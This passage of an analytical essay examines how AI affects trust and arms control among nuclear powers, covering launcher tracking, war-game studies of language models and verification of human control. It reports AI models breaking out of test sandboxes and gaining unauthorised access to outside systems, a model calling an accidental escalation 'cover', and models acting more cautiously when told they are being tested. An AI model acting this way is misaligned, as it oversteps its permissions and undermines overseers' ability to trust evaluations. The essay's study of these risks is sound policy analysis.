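Few measures need all nine nuclear-armed states. A hotline between Washington and Beijing needs only those two, and their promise to each other to keep nuclear launches under human control is useful even if Pakistan doesn't make one. The analysis in War on the Rocks also finds that two-party and many-party agreements may suit different conditions. Limits on weapons are more demanding because the same weapon can threaten several countries. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington,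 complained that the missiles Gorbachev gave up in Asia had helped defend the country against China, which had not signed the agreement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* explains that China won't consider reductions until the United States and Russia have made them.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that governments can adapt Cold War arms control to three nuclear peers. For example, the United States could hardly promise Russia not to develop software for finding missile submarines while still developing it for use against China, because most of the same sensors and programs would work against both. An agreement on such software would probably need all three countries, and each would have to trust the other two.

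## Why AI can defeat reassurance between states that mean well

AI could undo trust between Washington, Moscow and Beijing even if they were right to trust one another's intentions. A government that does not want war may still own software that seems able to find its rival's hidden missiles, or run an AI system that breaks into the rival's networks without orders. Its leaders may also take advice from a model that treats the rival's restraint as weakness.

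### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A mobile missile launcher survives by moving. An attacker that loses sight of it has to bombard every place it could have reached, which is practical only if the attacker can narrow down the area. Cold War schemes for targeting Soviet launchers relied on intelligence about their movement patterns. AI could combine data from drones and other sensors quickly enough to follow launchers in near real time.

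Even with perfect tracking, an attacker could miss a launcher because it keeps moving while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model in which an attacker using submarine-launched missiles that took ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to be confident of destroying one launcher. With nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby, the attacker would need only one or two. Even conventional weapons might be enough if they were launched from a few minutes' flight away.

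AI tracking is therefore most threatening when combined with weapons based close to the launchers. Conventional weapons are especially alarming because a threat to use them is much more believable than a nuclear threat. If such weapons appeared near a country's borders, its leaders might conclude that they had to use their missiles or lose them. The attacker would also feel pressure, because its opportunity would last only minutes.

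Submarines are harder to find. Sensors placed in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report a missile submarine as it passed, and AI could suggest where to search next. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz doubts that this would be enough. Monitoring even the British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors and advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI. On land, an attacker would have to follow every launcher in a large country at once and hit them all before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them.

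This assessment depends on how fast the technology moves, as Horowitz acknowledges. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers predicted, on average, that an algorithm able to do mathematical research was about forty-five years away. That forecast is already badly out of date. But most of the obstacles to tracking are physical, so faster progress in software would remove only some of them. Mobile launchers look somewhat more exposed than submarines, if only because the drones watching them don't have to communicate through water.

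A government that relies on these missiles can't take much comfort from this. At one of the 2017 workshops behind Geist and Lohn's paper, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one neural network learns to produce fakes realistic enough to fool another, and the group thought states could use such methods to hide their launchers. If these experts couldn't agree, a general staff that sees only fragments of its rival's programme is unlikely to be sure whether its own forces can be found. Geist and Lohn conclude that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing".

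Suppose a hypothetical state has 50 mobile launchers, and its rival can find and destroy each one with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. On average, ten would survive a first strike, and the chance of losing all 50 is about one in 70,000. Now suppose the state thinks there is a 10% chance that secret software has raised the probability to 0.999. Its estimate of the chance of losing all 50 then rises to nearly 10%, even if the software doesn't exist.

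A benign rival can't easily correct this mistake. If it showed how badly its software performs, the other side would learn how to hide and might still suspect the rival of holding back a better version. Geist and Lohn add that a capability that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works. One plausible reason is that the frightened state still has missiles to fire.

Methods for fooling AI could calm such a state or make matters worse. If it is confident it can hide its launchers from the software, it may trust its deterrent again. But a government that thinks it can fool its rival's warning system might decide that a surprise attack would work.

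### Acts that no government ordered

A rival's actions are usually better evidence of its intentions than its words. This is true only if its government chose those actions, and AI systems have begun to do things that nobody chose.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), they had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. TechSpot reports that the models had been told in their instructions that they were in simulations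 with no internet access, but that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left internet access available. One of the models extracted login credentials and got into a database of real records.

The open route was only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. In that test, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

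These were tests, not military operations, and the Claude models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards. But they are good evidence that an AI system can break into a real organisation without anyone at the developer wanting it to. They also show that the owner may take months to find out. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its staff found in August and added in a later assessment. A government with minutes to answer an accusation might not know whether its own system was responsible.

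AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports on papers by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both take part in a long-running dialogue on AI and national security. In their scenario, an AI system interferes with one country's nuclear command network, and that country's leaders have minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked. Sisson points out that the system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under someone else's control. The targeted country might struggle to tell any of these from an attack the other government ordered.

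In a policy brief from May, Jiang (2026) argues that AI complicates an existing entanglement of space, cyber and nuclear systems. For example, when a satellite or network serves both conventional and nuclear forces, an intruder targeting one may seem to be targeting the other. Jiang also describes a conflict that neither side sets out to start. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened.

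Suppose the victim of such an intrusion had put the chance that its rival is hostile at 0.1, and that a hostile rival would cause an intrusion of this kind in a given period with probability 0.5. How much the victim should change its estimate then depends on how often benign states cause such intrusions by accident. The table applies Bayes' rule to 1,000 imaginary rivals, 100 hostile and 900 benign.

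| Assumption | Hostile rivals that intrude | Benign rivals that intrude | Chance that an intruder is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign states intrude 1% of the time | 50 | 9 | 0.85 |
| Autonomous agents raise that to 10% | 50 | 90 | 0.36 |
| Hostile states also increase their rate to 90% | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |

An intrusion is close to proof of hostility when accidents are rare. If accidents are common, an accident becomes the more likely explanation, but far more benign states have an intrusion to explain, 90 instead of 9. An intrusion still lowers trust in the rival from 0.90 to 0.64, just below the two-thirds threshold used as an example earlier.

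The excuse also becomes more useful to a hostile state, which can break in on purpose and blame its software. If hostile states respond by intruding more often, as in the last row, the victim is back to even odds on whether the intruder is hostile. A direct channel for reporting incidents would help a benign government explain quickly, but a hostile government could use it to give the same explanation.

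If benign states have a 10% chance of causing an intrusion and hostile ones a 50% chance, a second intrusion would raise the probability that a state is hostile from 0.36 to 0.74, provided that accidents are independent. They may not be, because a fault that has let an AI system out once can easily do so again. A benign government that was slow to repair the fault would therefore soon look hostile.

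A government's chance of at least one intrusion by its AI agents could rise from 1% to about 10% just because it ran them ten times as often, with no change in the software or in its intentions. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found intrusions in six of them, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an organisation would have a 1% chance of at least one intrusion after about 236 runs and a 10% chance after about 2,500. The tests measured hacking ability with safeguards removed, so they are weak evidence of the true rate for military systems, but a tenfold increase in runs would have much the same effect at any low rate.

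### What language models do in war games

Leaders may also use AI to interpret what a rival is doing, and several groups of researchers have tested how language models handle crises between rivals. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

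Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once by deliberate choice and twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions.

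Restraint tended to have bad results. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back as it had announced, and it lost all of these games against the other models. Its opponents concluded that they could escalate safely. Under a deadline, the same model used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in every game, and opponents that had come to expect restraint were unprepared. In one of these games, Claude was well ahead and wrote that an unfulfilled nuclear threat suggested GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

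Much as the table above would suggest, only the player that had an accident knew that its action was unintended. Claude once wrote that an accidental escalation might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move.

There were exceptions. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In another game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it chose to de-escalate. So these models can recognise a security dilemma, and two restrained ones can stay restrained, but they didn't do so reliably.

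The design of the games probably accounts for much of the escalation. The instructions told players that they would lose allies or their regime if they backed down, and in one scenario that whoever struck first would probably survive. Strategic threats also gained players less territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. Every game was a contest for territory with one side cast as the aggressor, so none of them tested whether one benign state could reassure another. The models acted as leaders, not as advisers to humans, and no humans played the same games for comparison.

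*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) tested human participants as well as models. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the scenarios account for part of the models' apparent tendency to escalate. The people took a moderate position, and the models differed in how sharply they escalated. An earlier war-game study, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises, tested five older models and found that all were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation.

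The results were less alarming in a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the wording and the country being advised, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

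The gap between 2% and 95% arises partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games that long would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the pressure that builds during a game and the way Payne set up the scenarios.

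Jensen and colleagues' more worrying result for reassurance is that the models were inconsistent. They put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A government that asked such a model how to respond to a rival's conciliatory message might get opposite advice on two attempts, and the rival could not know which advice the government had received.

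A model that is cautious in a crisis is not necessarily open to an agreement. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. These figures probably overstate the models' hostility, because they could only accept or refuse. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The benchmark also lacks human answers for comparison and didn't offer private signals or requests for more information as options.

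Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, gives a reason to doubt that a government could reassure its rival by showing that its AI adviser had passed tests like these. He asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war in 32 situations. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model.

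The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. That factor was the chance of winning for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 of them with it. This was mainly because the chance of success counted for less; civilian deaths didn't clearly count for more. Chupilkin says the experiment doesn't establish deception, and the sentence was unusually blunt. But a benign government could sincerely present good test results to its rival and be wrong about how the system would behave in a crisis.

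### How far people trust the machine

Bad advice or a false warning does harm only if somebody acts on it. Horowitz describes three stages in how people's trust in a technology compares with its performance. In the first, enthusiasm leads people to overestimate the technology and rely on it too much to look for its errors, which psychologists call automation bias. In the second, disappointment or accidents reduce trust while the technology keeps improving, until people trust it less than they should. Horowitz calls this a trust gap. In the third, people have enough experience with the technology for their trust to match its performance.

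Automation bias is well documented outside nuclear forces. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz illustrates a trust gap with the American Civil War, when Union generals kept familiar muzzle-loading guns although better rifles were ready.

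In missile warning, an officer who trusts AI too much might pass on a false alarm that Stanislav Petrov would have questioned, while one who trusts it too little might ignore a system that correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. He allows that a small trust gap could be useful in attack detection, as a hedge against automation bias.

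AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is less worried. It argues that an elected leader who proposed putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons would soon lose office, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such power. It notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". This is a good argument against the fear that governments will hand the launch decision to AI. It is less convincing about AI advice and warnings, since the people in the automation-bias experiments also made the final decisions.

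Real attacks are so rare that experience may not correct trust in a warning system as it does elsewhere. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If better AI cut false alarms to one day in 100,000, that share would rise to about 9%, so most alarms would still be false. But most officers would serve a whole career without seeing a false alarm, so they would have little reason to doubt the system when it gave one.

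Horowitz focuses mainly on a technology's users, but a rival can misjudge it too. In the earlier example, the same early enthusiasm led a state to overestimate its enemy's tracking software. Two governments can also misjudge the same system in opposite ways. If the owner trusts it too little to rely on it while the rival thinks it works perfectly, the owner will not understand what the rival fears.

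### How AI could help

AI could also make reassurance easier, and the case for this is stronger than it might seem from the war games. Geist and Lohn argue that more reliable warning could make it easier for states to stay ready to launch on warning without launching by accident. Recognising an attack sooner would also help by leaving more time to think, since the psychological studies discussed earlier link careful thought with diplomacy.

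Tired, angry or badly trained officers also make mistakes, and AI could prevent some of these mistakes. Models have no real nuclear war to learn from, but Geist and Lohn note that human decision-makers don't either. Horowitz adds that many pessimistic arguments assume that armed forces will be careless. Militaries want their weapons to work and to stay under their control, and the difficulty of testing AI has already slowed its adoption in the United States.

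AI could also protect retaliatory forces. A country with few submarines or bombers might feel safer with uncrewed ones that could stay at sea or in the air for months. But humans would have weaker control over the weapons on board. These craft might also alarm rivals, as Russia's Poseidon drone alarmed Western observers.

In the boldest proposal that Geist and Lohn discuss, a state shares its AI adviser with its adversary. If both sides could see how the system would assess a given move, miscalculation should become much less likely. But the adversary could use this access to go right up to the point at which the system would recommend escalation, or to look for ways to trick it. Geist and Lohn reply that a safe system should withstand an enemy's inspection anyway, because its owner can't count on keeping it secret. The inconsistent answers in the benchmark suggest that current language models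 are a long way from meeting that standard.

The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes Shanahan's judgement that the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits, but it still argues for a limited role for AI. The two positions are compatible if AI is used to give people more time and not to replace them. Participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the danger is greatest just after AI makes something new possible, before anyone understands its limits. They expected the risk to fall as the technology improved, so it would be better to introduce such systems in peacetime than during a crisis.

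Horowitz expects governments that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, and those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. If one country gets better at tracking another's nuclear forces, it could therefore push the other into automating its warning or launch procedures too early. The first country would then face a greater risk of a launch by mistake, even if it had no intention of attacking.

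## What can be verified about AI in a nuclear force

If better tracking of missiles pushes a frightened government into automating its launch procedures, its rivals will want to know how far the automation goes. Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that when monitoring is good enough to expose cheating immediately, a state doesn't need to trust its rival, even if that rival wants to overturn the existing order. But they also find that states rarely agree to monitoring this good. Software inside a nuclear command network looks even harder to monitor than the weapons they studied.

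AMC Insights (2026), a series on arms control from Uppsala University, argues that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that this moment passed when post-Soviet optimism collapsed. If so, verification is available mainly to states that trust each other enough to have little need for it. History supports this argument better for inspections than for monitoring in general. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that under some of their treaties Washington and Moscow tracked each other's weapons using only satellites, and presumably spies, which did not require the other's permission. Satellites can detect very little about AI, so checking it would mostly require the rival's cooperation.

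### Four claims to check

When a government says that people control its nuclear weapons, a sceptical rival might want to check any of four claims.

| Claim | Nearest equivalent for missiles | Why AI makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| A declared system exists and does the job described | Counting the missiles at a declared base | A server looks the same whatever it runs |
| A person must authorise any launch | Confirming that there are no missiles outside the declared bases | A single hidden automatic route makes the claim false |
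| That person exercises real judgement | None | The best evidence would appear only in a crisis |
| The software behaves as claimed | Tracking a test flight by radar | Software may behave differently in a test |

Requiring a person's authorisation is stricter than letting a person intervene. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2012 Pentagon definition that calls a human "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but doesn't have to approve it. A visitor would see an officer at a console in both cases. To tell them apart, the visitor would have to find out what happens when the officer does nothing. Su and colleagues write that countries understand "human control" differently and may equate it with either arrangement.

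Even a system that waits for a human order can leave the person giving it with nothing to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines a chain of command with no people between the satellite and radar data and the confident recommendation that reaches the national leader. The leader is in the loop but has only the information the AI supplies. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that AI may work so quickly that operators become observers. NTI (2025), an American nuclear security organisation, reports its scientific advisers' concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient.

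Phrases such as "meaningful human control" come closer to describing what a worried rival wants to know. Russia opposes putting them into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear definition in international law. This may be an excuse, but inspectors do need a definition before they can report that a state has met the requirement.

### Why missiles are easier

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) see no equivalent for AI of the physical measurements used in nuclear arms control, which trained people on either side can validate for themselves. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), thirty American inspectors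 lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried an SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz write that experts developed a detector that told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons.

Missiles are also easier to verify than software. Inspectors who count 50 missiles on Monday can assume that there are about 50 on Tuesday, because building more takes a factory and a lot of time. Copying a program takes minutes, so counting copies is pointless. A state could install an approved version before an inspection and put the old one back afterwards. And the programs that matter most run on secret networks, which a general staff would be very reluctant to open to a rival's inspectors.

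Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A silo is large, stays in one place and has few other uses. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold many commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A military server is more like the fermenter.

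Baker's history of nuclear verification covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest monitoring system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure, but the record is short, includes at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and would not show cheating that nobody detected. Under weaker systems, inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Any early agreement on AI in nuclear forces would probably depend on declarations too, and a server is far easier to hide than a plant for making nuclear material.

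### What each method can prove

The simplest step is for each state to declare which AI systems it uses in its nuclear forces and what they do. A declaration proves only that the state was willing to make it, but it gives inspectors something to compare with what they find. This is why the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons require states to report the amount and location of all their nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into verifying that declared uses are as claimed and verifying that there are no undeclared ones. Declarations help with the first part but do almost nothing to reveal undeclared uses.

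Satellites can photograph some of the forces that software serves, such as silos under construction or mobile launchers leaving their garrisons, but not the software itself. These images are useful because, as Lin argues, the danger of AI in nuclear command depends on the rest of a country's nuclear posture. A state with no vulnerable silos has less reason to launch on warning, so a mistake by its warning software matters less. But a state could change from human to automatic launch without moving anything that a satellite could photograph.

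A state could also invite observers to watch a crew carry out a launch drill. The observers would learn that the procedure exists and that people can follow it. They would learn more if the crew deliberately ignored a valid order and the equipment then did nothing. Neither drill rules out a second route to launch somewhere else. Suppose a state has fitted three of its 60 launch centres with a hidden automatic mode. Observers who choose ten centres at random have a 43% chance of including at least one of the three. They would then have to notice the hidden mode, which might be a few lines of code that stay inactive during visits.

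Drills could provide some evidence about judgement as well. A military might send its officers false AI warnings without telling them it was a test, and publish how often they rejected them. Rejecting 18 out of 20 would show that the officers do more than approve whatever appears on the screen. But outsiders would have to take the figure on trust, and details of the two failures could help someone fake an attack.

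Governments could exchange the standards by which they test their systems. Perry World House thinks this is easier for AI than for most military technology, because AI comes from the commercial world, where testing practices are already partly public. Knowing a rival's standard shows whether its engineers understand the problem, but not whether they applied the standard or whether the system passed. Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses suggest what a standard might contain. He asks, among other things, whether people have time to review the output, whether there is a clear right answer to compare it with, and whether the rest of the system keeps working without the AI. A state could demonstrate the last of these by switching the AI off in front of visitors. A warning system's output is hard to check against a right answer, since there are no real nuclear attacks to test it on.

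Cryptographic commitments deal with the worry that a state will change its software after showing it. They rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. The procedure has three steps:

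1. The owner combines the program with a long random number, computes the fingerprint and gives it to the rival. The random number stops the rival from testing guesses about the program.
2. The owner keeps the program and the number secret.
3. If a dispute arises, the owner reveals both, and the rival recomputes the fingerprint to see whether it matches.

A match proves that the owner had this exact program on the day it handed over the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the program works well, that it ever ran in a warning centre, or that no other program ran beside it. No government will want to take the final step of showing its warning software to the country it is watching. Zero-knowledge proofs might help, because they establish that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Daley accepts that they can limit what a check reveals, but notes that they can't settle how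 much remaining risk a government should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

Hardware attestation ties the fingerprint to a machine. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes the fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the result with its key. A verifier then compares the signed fingerprint with the one the two sides agreed on. If the chip can be trusted, the verifier knows what that chip loaded, but learns nothing about other chips. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to allow a chip whose design it didn't control to report from its nuclear command network. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. As alternatives, they suggest devices that both sides have vetted, which would intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure things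 like power use.

Their analysis covers only uses of AI that require thousands of specialised chips for several months. Training a leading model takes that much computing power, but a program that distinguishes missile plumes from sunlight may need very little. A state that monitors large data centres could therefore learn something about the models its rival is developing but miss the one in the rival's warning centre.

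Lin sees little use in the remaining option, on-site inspection, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code it is actually running, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose fairly easily. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They concede that many of the ideal technical methods aren't feasible yet, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. The disagreement is partly about which sites are inspected. Inspectors in a data centre can count chips. In a command post, they could at least check whether any cables run from the warning computer to the launch equipment, but they would learn much less from looking at the computer itself.

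People may provide better evidence than monitoring devices. It took a defector, for example, to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, and note that these need little new technology. The weakness is that people who help a state cheat may be loyal to it or good at lying. But no chip records whether the officers in a warning centre really question the AI's output, and the officers themselves know.

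### How much a clean inspection is worth

A clean inspection is a signal of compliance, but a state that cheats may also pass. Let *d* be the probability that an inspection detects an existing violation. If every hostile state cheats and every benign state complies and passes, the chance of imitation, *m* in the earlier formula for signals, is 1 − *d*. If trust starts at 0.4, a clean inspection raises it to the lower threshold of 2/3 only if *d* is at least 0.67, and to the higher threshold of 6/7 only if *d* is at least 0.89. An inspection that catches four cheats in five would therefore satisfy a government whose missiles are safe, but not one that fears for its missiles.

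The assumption that every hostile state cheats makes a clean inspection stronger evidence that a state is benign. If only half of hostile states cheated on this particular agreement and the rest complied for now, even a perfect inspection would raise trust only to 0.57. It would show that the state had complied, not that it was benign. That may be enough for a government worried about one specific danger, such as automatic launch.

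Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a cheat, the cheat would escape all six with a probability of 0.12. That makes *d* about 0.88, which is almost enough for the higher threshold. But independence is a strong assumption, because an undeclared program in an unknown building defeats several layers at once.

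Every extra layer can also raise a false alarm. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 states cheat, and that an inspection flags 80% of the states that cheat and 10% of those that don't. It would raise 170 alarms, 80 of them real and 90 false. Only 47% of the alarms would be real, so a government that treated an alarm as proof would be wrong more often than right. A clean result would be much more reliable, because only 20 of the 830 states that pass would be cheating.

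Inspecting software would probably produce many false alarms. An urgent security patch changes the program's fingerprint, and from outside this looks exactly like a forbidden substitution. A second, independent inspection with the same error rates would help. Of the 170 suspects, it would flag 64 cheats and 9 honest states, so 88% of the states that failed twice would be cheats. But the honest states would have to let inspectors in again after a false accusation.

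### What inspectors learn by looking

Higher detection rates require more openness, and Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no arrangement can do both, and the two states keep arming even though a deal would leave each better off.

They work this out in a model where one state might arm and the other might monitor it. In the simplest kind of deal, the arming state admits no inspectors and the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success is immediately obvious to everyone. If the effort fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. Let *G* be the value to the arming state of having the new weapons, compared with what it gets once the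 deal has collapsed, and let *S* be the largest reward that the monitoring state can afford to offer for compliance. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the deal can hold only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward that a cheating state would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out. The right side is what the state expects to gain by cheating. If λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, that gain is 3. If spies and satellites give a τ of 0.1, the expected loss is only 1.9, so the state will cheat. For the deal to hold, τ must be at least 0.22.

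A state with poor intelligence could try to compensate by sending inspectors, but this also poses the security problem, since inspectors may recruit agents or identify targets for a future strike. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

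The same difficulty arose between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections because they would have shown how weak its forces were. France would not accept limits without inspections, because it wanted to be sure that Germany was still weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed to limit weapons that each could monitor on its own, and added inspections in the rare cases where these revealed little.

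AI in nuclear command seems to be among the hardest systems to inspect without exposing weaknesses to an attacker. An inspector who confirms exactly how a launch order is authorised also learns which people and links an attacker would need to destroy to prevent retaliation. Inspecting the warning software would show what it fails to detect. The state with the smaller or more exposed arsenal has the most to lose from such inspections.

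*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that improved monitoring doesn't always make arms control easier, because states have to weigh the benefits of information against the harm it can do. Daley sees the same tradeoff in an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare their largest AI training runs in advance. Even a bare series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A state that fears this will release less information. Its rival will then have more doubt about compliance and ask for more access, which makes the fear worse.

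Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what the other side collected and kept. He cites recent work that reduced leaks of this kind in six limited verification tasks, but doesn't think it shows that the method would work against a hostile government.

### Why states wait

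States seldom agree on limits before any of them has a system to hide, though that might seem the best time to do it. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper last revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) blames secrecy. A state that leads in a technology keeps its work secret so that others can't copy it. Its rivals keep their own work secret too, so the leader can't tell how quickly they are catching up. While it believes its lead is safe, it sees no reason to give anything up. By the time it learns otherwise, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is in a race it can't win.

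Canfil argues that early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leader that has reason to think its lead will be short. He supports the argument with a formal model, data on agreements of this kind since 1850, and two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. Perry World House cites his 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* when discussing a related obstacle, governments' desire to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology.

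Companies release models that anyone can test, so governments have a fair idea of who is ahead in commercial AI. They know far less about what a rival's military has done with it, and Canfil's argument seems strongest there. Perry World House is more optimistic and considers the usual obstacles overstated. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement reached now could still cover systems whose form isn't settled. That is plausible for a large command network, but less so for a single program in a warning centre, because a military could install one in a routine upgrade and would then have something to hide.

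### Whether anyone can verify human control

Lin, the most pessimistic, concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and advises states to manage the risks through restraint in their own programmes. Saltini adds that even if all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared that humans would have the final say, there would be "no simple way to verify this". A rival could not settle the matter by studying the software either. Fujimoto and Benz consider the methods for interpreting neural networks too immature to give conclusive evidence, and Saltini notes that making a model easier to interpret currently reduces its performance. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers had no active discussions about how to enforce the principle of human control.

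Timing further strengthens the pessimists' case. A state could keep its promise for ten years, pass every inspection, and then switch to automatic launch in the first hour of a crisis by loading a program it had kept ready. A state that broke a promise about missiles needed time to build and deploy them, which gave its rival time to respond. Daley similarly argues that finding a violation after a state has trained and copied a large model provides "information, not a warning".

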